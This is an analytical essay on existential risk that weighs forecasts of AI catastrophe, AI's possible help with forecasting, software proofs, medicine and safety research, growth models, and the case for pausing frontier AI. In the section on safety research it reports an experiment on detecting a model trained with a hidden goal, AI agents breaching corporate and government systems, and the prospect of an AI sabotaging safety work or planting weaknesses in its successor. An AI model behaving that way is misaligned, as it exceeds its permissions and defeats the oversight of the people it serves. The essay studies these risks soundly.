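The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they republished in 2026, that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none for AI, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but there is no such theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, which may be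 no more than a guess, however precise the number looks.

Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. Governments owe people an explanation when restricting what they can do, and a risk estimate without a sound method does not provide one. A ban on releasing open-weight models, for example, would burden people who may reasonably reject the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risks as research, and Narayanan advises the LEAP project.

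The best reply is that governments cannot avoid acting on some view of the future. Carlsmith points out that people's actions often amount to bets about what will happen, even when nobody has written down a probability. A government that does nothing about AI because the estimates are unreliable is betting that the risk is small, with no better evidence than Hubinger has for 10%. Governments also spend heavily on preventing nuclear war without an agreed estimate of its probability.

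The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act asks companies to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) finds no consensus on which methods qualify. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system.

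Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single figure such as 10% should not justify a burdensome restriction. But many useful measures do not depend on the exact figure. The incidents of 2026 are enough reason to isolate test systems from the internet and let outsiders investigate failures, whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 20%. The size of the risk matters much more for more burdensome measures, such as limits on open-weight models or a pause in development. To justify these, governments would need to explain which steps towards catastrophe they consider likely, and why, so that critics could challenge each one.

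### Whether the risk is a low-probability one

A 0.12% risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is low in the everyday sense, since an event with that probability almost certainly will not happen. Yet it is twelve times Ord's estimate for all natural risks over the next century. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 0.12% risk would mean about 10 million expected deaths among people alive today. Most of the other estimates are not low even in the everyday sense, including the median researcher's answer in 2023 and Carlsmith's first estimate, which were both 5%.

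The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is unknown, and informed people's estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than 100. "Low-probability" is therefore the wrong label for this risk. It suits large asteroids, because astronomers have counted most of them and calculated their orbits, but applying it to AI would present the sceptics' judgement as an established fact. "High-probability" would also be wrong, because nobody has shown that the later steps towards extinction are likely.

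## What advanced AI could do against the other risks

Many people who worry about advanced AI also hope it will protect humanity from other dangers. It might warn governments of a war, secure the software that runs a power grid, or speed up the search for a vaccine. AI systems have already produced useful results in several of these areas, but there is much less evidence that they have lowered any existential risk.

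### Forecasting

AI has made forecasts much cheaper and faster. According to an *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Governments could therefore get forecasts on hundreds of dangers and update them every day.

AI forecasts have also become more accurate. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI model on ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from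 Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. The company has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

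Live contests also suggest that AI and human forecasters are close. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, though. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a match between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by about 20 points per question a year earlier, but this time they won by only 0.26, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

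Most of these questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Governments more often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a nuclear war would be if the United States and Russia halved their arsenals. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

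Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. A country that builds bomb shelters may be more likely to suffer a nuclear attack because governments build shelters when they already fear one, rather than because shelters cause attacks. Researchers at the institute are testing whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation in Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike in a real nuclear crisis, they can reload a saved position and change one thing.

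AI forecasts can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a share price will rise and a 60% chance that it will not. If the model sold bets that pay $1 at those odds, someone could buy both for 90 cents and be certain of winning a dollar. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) looked for such guaranteed profits in forecasts about share prices. It found substantial inconsistency, which grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. Forecasts of catastrophes have many such connections, since the risk of a catastrophe from any cause includes the risk from nuclear war.

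Rare catastrophes are especially hard to use as a test of forecasting skill. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001, and someone who gave it a 0.01% chance scores almost zero. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but their scores differ by only about a thousandth of the 0.101 that GPT-4.5, the best model in the October 2025 comparison, averaged on ForecastBench, so a forecasting contest is unlikely to show which of them was right.

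Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that forecasts of smaller disasters might help, because people can check them against what happens. This is reasonable for epidemics, which vary widely in size, but less useful for mirror bacteria, since no smaller disaster of that kind has occurred.

Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These problems are famous open questions in mathematics, and in September OpenAI announced that its system had solved one about fluid flow. Forecasts made by AI may therefore be least reliable about AI, the danger that most forecasters rank highest.

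### Securing software

A cyberattack is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but power grids, laboratories and nuclear warning systems depend on software. Programmers usually test a program by running it on many inputs to see whether it crashes, but they cannot try every input. A mathematical proof can rule out a crash for all inputs within stated limits. Experts can write such proofs by hand, but this takes years, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*.

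In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude turned existing tests into precise mathematical statements and wrote about 180 million lines of proof. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs. One appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes, which ordinary testing would be unlikely to try.

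A separate program called Rocq checked these proofs, so people can trust them without having to trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the system try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine closely.

But a proof covers only what it states. Anthropic's proofs apply to simple programs for one type of chip in a simulated operating system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error that the author found in the unverified software beneath a verified compression program.

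People must also state correctly what a program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. It found 11 from the code alone and 20 when researchers also told it the rules. Some of this success may have come from memory, because later models recalled most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall, so the skill is at least partly real.

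The same skill helps attackers. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers at OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Calif used AI to examine it and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers in the summer of 2026, according to Cybersecurity360's *PHP2Shell* (2026). An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password. Wiz's researchers told Help Net Security that the underlying faults were decades old, and that showing how to exploit them would have been close to the limit of what humans could do without AI.

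The maintainers planned to announce the flaws on 22 October, so that website owners could install the fixes before attackers knew what to look for. But Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Details leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers released the fixes a day early. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that attacks followed within hours of the leak, and that one security firm confirmed several cases of exploitation.

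A fix protects only the people who install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The foundation that maintains the language had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and its team had known about the underlying fault for two years. Anthropic had warned in May that flaws were becoming easier to find than to fix, as Help Net Security reported. Defenders could gain a lasting advantage if proofs removed whole classes of flaws, but for now faster discovery also creates more work for people who are already short of time.

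### Science and medicine

AI has designed several promising drugs. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to generate millions of possible antibiotics. They made 24, and seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory. Two also reduced infections in mice. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has been tested in a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose had slightly better lung function, while those on a placebo had slightly worse. The trial was too small to establish how well the drug works, and none of these drugs would stop a viral pandemic.

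The results on vaccines and detection are closer to what a pandemic would require. In 2023 researchers at Harvard and Oxford reported that an AI model trained on data from before COVID-19 could predict the virus's later mutations about as well as laboratory experiments did. Vaccine designers could use such predictions to prepare for new variants, but they could also help someone design a virus that resists vaccines. In 2024 another group used AI to find signs of about 160,000 virus species in existing genetic data. Many were too different from known viruses for ordinary database searches to recognize. Such a tool could help a wastewater monitoring network recognize an unfamiliar pathogen, though these networks are still at the pilot stage.

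AI can also search old telescope images. Astronomers reported in 2022 that volunteers and a machine-learning system had found about 1,700 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, roughly 1,000 of which matched no known asteroid. This has little effect on existential risk, because most of the objects orbit between Mars and Jupiter, and surveys have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across. Software also cannot find a comet that is still too faint for any telescope to record.

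Better designs help only if people can test and manufacture them. If AI speeds up only the design stage, untested designs accumulate and the delays move to later stages, such as trials and production.

Scientists settled on the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020, but American regulators authorized it 342 days after the genome's release. If AI had made the design instantly, people would have had the vaccine two days sooner. AI could save more time by preparing vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, or by helping to plan trials and factories. But doctors would still have to wait to see whether volunteers became ill, and workers would still have to build and run the factories.

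### Safety research and the trustworthy helper

AI might also reduce the danger from AI. If it could do years of safety research in a few months, developers might learn to control more powerful systems before building them. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked an AI agent to find it. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, and combining many investigations raised the success rate to 42%. Today's models are much more capable, but the experiment was easier to score than real safety work because the researchers already knew the answer. If an agent finds no hidden goal in a new model, researchers cannot tell whether the model has none or the agent missed it.

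One objection is that an AI used to reduce other risks must itself be trustworthy. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A reckless system might cut corners in safety research, and one with hidden aims might deliberately leave a weakness in the next model.

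The objection is weakest where people can check the result without trusting the system that produced it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's checker confirmed the proof, and that programmers have written several versions of the checker's core in different languages to compare their results.

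Safety research has no equivalent checker for its most important questions. Nobody knows how to write "this model will never seek power" as a mathematical statement, let alone prove it. Proofs about software would not have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, because people had connected the tests to the internet by mistake.

Developers can have several models review each other's work, but, as with overlapping safety arguments for a collider, this adds little if the models share a weakness. It is safer to give AI narrow tasks whose results people can confirm by experiment, though this gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive.

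Trust is a problem for treaties too. AI can speed up the search for weapons that are visible from above, but inspectors would still have to count the warheads. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri used AI to help find missile sites in satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometres of China. The search took 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours for people working without AI.

A government is also unlikely to accept an accusation of cheating from a rival's AI system. Both sides might accept simple software that they had each examined, and a proof that it did only what the treaty allowed. Such a proof might show that an instrument for checking warheads reported only whether a warhead was genuine, without revealing its design. Governments would still have to agree to the inspections, which is the part of arms control that has recently failed.

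### Whether the benefits outweigh the added risk

AI lowers the total risk this century only if

share of the other risk it removes × other risk > risk it adds

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. That leaves 0.62% for everything else, so AI would have to remove more than about 61% of the other risk (0.38 ÷ 0.62) to offset the risk it adds. By Ord's estimates, even removing all of the other risk would not offset the risk from AI.

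The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts. The figures for LEAP's experts and the AIRO models, both from the Forecasting Research Institute, cover catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

| Estimate | Risk from AI | Other risk | Share AI must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.62% | 61% |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 3% | 3% | 100% |
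| LEAP experts, global catastrophe | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| AIRO models, global catastrophe | 12.3% | 6.7% | 184% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 6.7% | 150% |

AI cannot remove more than 100% of the other risk, so in the rows that would require this, it raises the total risk however helpful it is. Those are the rows where AI accounts for more than half of the total. LEAP's experts attribute about two thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, and about 30% if it is slow. With slow progress, AI would need to remove only about 43% of the other risk to offset the risk it adds.

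These results are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look, partly because the medians for separate risks need not sum to the median for the total. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war and engineered pathogens sum to 0.084%, less than a seventh of the 0.62% left for all non-AI risks after subtracting AI's share. If those two dangers made up nearly all of the non-AI risk, AI could not offset the 0.38% it adds even by eliminating them.

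Forecasters' estimates of the other risks may also already include AI's help. If the superforecasters expected AI to reduce the other risk from 1% to 0.62%, AI would remove 0.38 percentage points, as much as it adds. It would therefore offset its own risk by eliminating 38% of the other risk rather than 61%. If Ord's estimates also include AI's help, the share AI must eliminate falls from an impossible 150% to 60%. Nobody knows how much help each forecaster assumed.

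AI can also make other dangers worse. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that some AI abilities would make a large human-caused epidemic several times as likely. A forecast has to subtract that increase from any reduction in epidemic risk that AI brings, unless it already counts the increase as part of the risk from AI.

The calculation also leaves out benefits after 2100. Suppose AI were dangerous only in the first century, while the other dangers continued at 0.62% a century for a thousand years. AI would then have to remove only about 6% of the other risk in each century to make up for the 0.38% it added. That depends on humanity keeping control of AI for the whole thousand years, which is at least as uncertain as any of the forecasts.

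Finally, the calculation treats AI as a single technology. Software that searches telescope images or predicts mutations adds very little to the risk of losing control of AI, and people could use it without building the most powerful general systems. But the security proofs required a leading general model, and automated safety research probably would too, so some of the most valuable help may come from the most dangerous systems.

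## Whether faster technological progress lowers the total risk

New technology protects people from some dangers and creates others, and AI is the most disputed case. It is therefore unclear whether humanity would be safer if technology as a whole advanced faster. The answer depends largely on whether a danger builds up over time or comes from the technological change itself.

### State risk and transition risk

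State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, each year that governments keep thousands of nuclear weapons adds to the chance of a nuclear war. Transition risk comes with a single change, such as the arrival of a new technology, however long the change takes. Moving quickly out of a dangerous condition lowers state risk, but hurrying a change can raise transition risk because people have less time to find and correct mistakes.

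Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until a new technology makes it safe, and that introducing the technology carries a one-off risk of 5%. If the technology takes 100 years to arrive, the state risk comes to 9.5%, and the total risk is

1 − 0.905 × 0.95 ≈ 14%

If the technology arrives in 50 years, the state risk is only 4.9%. But if rushing raises the one-off risk from 5% to more than about 9.6%, the total risk is above 14%, and humanity would have been safer developing the technology more slowly.

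Faster progress can also raise a state risk temporarily before lowering it. The forum post *book review existential risk and growth* describes a scenario in which growth briefly raises the risk of nuclear war from 0.2% a year to 0.8%, after which better safety measures cut it to 0.05%. If the dangerous period lasted 20 years, it would add roughly 12 percentage points of risk. The later saving of 0.15 points a year would take another 80 years to offset that increase.

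### Growth that pays for safety

The best-known case for speed comes from the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the annual risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity's total exposure is the annual risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels, and

chance of survival = exp(−total exposure)

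If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level of technology, so the total exposure halves. Halving an exposure of 0.4, for example, raises the chance of survival from 67% to 82%. If progress stops, the annual risk never changes, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 700 years.

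Faster progress lowers the total risk in this model only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast progress is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they give up a larger share of their income for safety. The annual risk can then rise at first and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

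In one simulation, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of just over 1% from the sudden advance would cancel that benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk, where their results are mixed. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people introduce it, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people take the same risks sooner. Speed raises the total risk if introducing two technologies at once is more than twice as dangerous as introducing one. Safety spending can offset this when one measure covers many dangers. For example, a wastewater monitoring network protects against all the biological experiments under way, whereas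 every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate could easily be high. Their conclusion assumes, among other things, that all technologies speed up together. If dangerous technology speeds up but protective policies improve only with time, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival, in one of their examples to zero.

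The other assumption is that governments spend about as much on safety as their citizens' interests justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley think governments spend far too little. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. History supports this objection, since the United States was one of the world's richest countries when its nuclear arsenal passed 30,000 weapons in the 1960s.

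### Whether the danger is temporary

The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that existential risk is high now but will later fall for good. Thorstad argues that its supporters have mostly asserted it, and that without it, reducing existential risk is worth much less than they think.

Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 in every century, for ever. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect six centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth

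1/6 × 6 = 1 century

The result is the same for any constant risk, because a higher risk makes safety this century more important but also leaves a shorter future to protect. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, humanity could expect 10,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk would be worth about 1,700 centuries. Anyone who wants to reduce existential risk for the sake of a vast future therefore needs some reason to think the risk will fall.

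Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper. But he objects that the original model made consumption the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since answered this objection by changing the model so that technology causes the danger. They have not shown that governments will behave as the model requires.

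Clancy collects some evidence that societies respond to danger. The share of research devoted to health has risen as countries have become richer. American government funding for 107 groups of diseases is roughly in line with the number of deaths each group causes, and after May 2020 about 5% of new academic papers concerned COVID-19. This is good evidence about dangers that kill many people and leave the rest to learn from them, but much weaker evidence about a danger that could leave no survivors the first time it occurs.

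Clancy also calculates annual risks from the XPT's forecasts. The experts' forecasts imply that the annual chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity will rise from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13%. That fits the hypothesis, but only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity.

Supporters of the hypothesis do not need to be sure of it. If there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 per century, removing this century's risk is still worth about 170 centuries on average. This reply is sound if future lives count as much as present ones and 10% is a reasonable estimate. To answer Thorstad's challenge, supporters still have to defend that estimate.

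### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy asks whether the world would be better off if science stopped for a year. He estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year and accounts for just over half of the annual gain in life expectancy. But it also brings forward, by a year, a period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

If such viruses killed people without ending civilization, the benefits of science would outweigh its dangers as long as the dangers added less than about 0.13% to each person's annual risk of death. Clancy derives much lower figures from the XPT, 0.002% from the superforecasters and 0.04% from the experts, so faster science would clearly be good on either estimate.

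The possibility of extinction changes the result. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of 0.00016%, and the experts' forecasts imply 0.023%. With the experts' figure, pausing science is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the present world's wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, but the two groups have been about equally accurate so far, so their records give little reason to choose between them.

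Clancy's main calculation assumes that science brings the dangerous period forward without helping to end it. If science brought the end forward by as much as the beginning, the period would stay the same length, and faster science would be worth supporting at much higher levels of danger. A pause would also achieve nothing if scientists had already published the dangerous knowledge. But modest improvements in defence would not be enough. Clancy calculates that a programme that sped up science by a year would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2% to make extinction less likely, whereas he estimates that a year of science lowers death rates from familiar causes by about 0.26%.

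### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Faster growth might be worth having even if it makes humanity less safe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, and in the United States today it is worth about six times.

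How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich and carries a one in three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

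Jones also calculates the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting for permanently faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) does the same for an AI that takes over the economy and raises growth to 30% a year.

| Risk aversion | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and death rates halved | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
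| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

Longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do, because people are trading one risk of death directly for another. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because consumption can add only a limited amount of wellbeing.

At a coefficient of about 1, Growiec and Prettner accept even more risk than Jones does in exchange for higher incomes alone. At higher coefficients they accept far less, mainly because they place a much higher value on life. Their acceptable risk of 0.28% implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. If they used Jones's ratio of six instead and kept their other assumptions, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. The 0.28% figure is weak support for their conclusion that the world spends too little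 on AI safety, though that conclusion may well be right.

Both studies also assume that a world without advanced AI has no existential risk. If AI would protect against other catastrophes, people should accept more risk to develop it. But Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk.

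### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilization that discovers it. In a thought experiment quoted in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not ban all three materials, and a few people in any large population would want to use the bomb.

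Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it first becomes much better at preventing crimes and settling disputes between countries. If this is true, growth alone will not bring safety, because a rich society could still discover a technology that devastates it. The Next Web (2019) lists four ways Bostrom thinks people might protect themselves: restricting technology, reducing the number of people with dangerous motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and creating effective global governance. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

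The main objection is that preventive policing on this scale would require constant surveillance of everyone, which could itself cause an existential catastrophe. A government that could stop anyone from secretly building a weapon could also stop any opposition, and an inescapable dictatorship would destroy most of humanity's potential. If surveillance cut the risk from black balls from 2% to 1% a century but created a 1.5% risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk would rise. Surveillance might also radicalize some of the people it was meant to stop.

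This is a strong objection to building such a system now, when nobody has found a black ball. It is weaker against narrow controls, such as screening DNA orders, which reveal little about most people's lives. If someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city, many people would probably accept surveillance they would reject today, so designing limits on that surveillance in advance would be useful.

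### Choosing which technologies come first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it as an alternative to speeding up or slowing down everything. If a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twenty, people will be exposed for ten years. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years and bringing the defence forward by five would eliminate that exposure without changing the overall pace of progress.

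In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues point out that governments already favour low-emission technologies to limit climate change, and they propose applying the same principle to other dangers. Some technologies reduce the risk from another technology, while others are safer substitutes for it. An article in Foreign Affairs gives the example of restraining biological research that people could turn into weapons while funding wastewater monitoring.

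Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He favours technologies, such as indoor air cleaning and secure software, that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. This approach would avoid much of the danger of mass surveillance. But voluntary defences might not be enough if a single person could destroy a city with common materials.

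The policy works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are protective. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued, in a passage Clancy quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would fail within about a decade. Many technologies support his view. Software that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a system that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth could in principle steer one towards it.

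Other cases are much easier to judge. An air filter has no obvious use as a weapon, and biologists recognized the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. Von Neumann also thought that military secrecy could contain a technique for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if powerful AI is close. The policy can therefore reduce risk without a complete list of good and bad technologies, if governments start with the clearest cases and watch for new uses.

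Competition is a more serious obstacle, but it mainly affects attempts to slow dangerous technology. A country that stops developing a weapon may only fall behind its rivals. If the leading developer is six months ahead and pauses for a year, the most advanced technology is delayed by at most six months, and a less careful developer may build it. Delaying dangerous technology therefore usually requires an agreement that rivals can verify. Speeding up defences is the more dependable part of the policy, because a country that cleans its indoor air, for example, is safer whatever its rivals do.

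### Solar geoengineering

Some technologies reduce one risk and add another. Aircraft could release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form the same reflective particles that a large volcanic eruption produces. This could cool the planet quickly if the climate turned out to be far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect.

The particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries. Aircraft would therefore have to keep replacing the particles. If the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming and the flights stopped, most of that warming would return within a decade or two. The world has recently been warming by 0.2°C to 0.3°C a decade, so crops and ecosystems would have to adapt several times faster than they do now.

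A short interruption would do little harm, because another country could restart the flights before most of the particles had gone. The greater danger is a war or pandemic that stops the flights everywhere. The survivors would face rapid warming when they were least able to cope.

Suppose geoengineering halves Ord's 0.1% existential risk from climate change this century, a saving of 0.05 percentage points. LEAP's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If each such catastrophe stopped the flights, and the sudden warming turned one in 100 of them into a collapse without recovery, it would add

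0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

to the existential risk, twice what geoengineering had removed. If only one in 1,000 became unrecoverable, geoengineering would remove five times as much risk as it added. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The risk also depends on how people use the technology. If countries hid 0.2°C of warming while cutting their emissions, little warming would return if the flights stopped, but hiding 3°C while emissions continued would create a state risk that lasted for generations. Research on geoengineering could help governments in an emergency, but they would be unwise to rely on geoengineering as a substitute for cutting emissions.

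### Slowing frontier AI

The argument about speed matters most for frontier AI, the most capable systems. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause, which researchers and commentators were still debating in 2026. That January, the business newsletter 2PM claimed in *Strategy* (2026) that a pause only lengthens humanity's exposure to existing dangers such as nuclear weapons. But in April, Growiec and Prettner concluded that if people cannot eliminate the extinction risk, it may be better not to develop AI that can replace all human labour.

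2PM based this on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, but its conclusion goes further than theirs. They say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, and in their main models all technology speeds up or slows down together. A pause limited to frontier AI would still allow progress on vaccines, clean air and most other defences.

Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much risk a delay in advanced AI would add. He puts the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 6.7% over a century, or 0.07% a year. Even if advanced AI removed all of that risk as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lower the total risk if it cut his 10% risk from AI to less than about 9.94%. The superforecasters' estimates are much lower, but a year's delay would still have to cut their 0.38% risk from AI by only about a fiftieth.

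Such a small improvement seems achievable if developers use the year well. The forum thread *existential risk and economic growth* mentions an argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower progress would give safety researchers time to catch up. But these researchers might learn little without more advanced systems to study. Developers could also keep buying chips during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ended.

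The stronger argument against delaying AI is that AI could prevent ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would immediately halve death rates, as in Jones's most optimistic scenario, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the extinction risk by about 0.36 percentage points to save as many lives. AI is unlikely to halve death rates so quickly, because new treatments need trials and factories, so a year's delay would probably lead to far fewer deaths than this.

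A pause might even be the best choice in Jones's model. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends the model to cover delays. In August 2025, after a correction to the code, the extended model showed that a pause was optimal in some cases.

Whether a pause could last is much less certain. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders and company executives may make the decision for everyone, and that competition may push them to take risks most people would refuse. The best open-weight models have been four to eight months behind proprietary ones, so a pause limited to the leading companies might gain less than a year. Buterin suggested in 2025 that governments should prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency. That would cover far more developers, but would require control over most advanced chips and require rival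 governments to agree.

Spending more on safety requires no such agreement. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates from this that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The result depends on how much risk the money would remove, and safety researchers probably could not use that much well straight away. But the case for spending far more than today is stronger than the case for a pause of any particular length, because a country can start spending alone and stop if the work proves useless.
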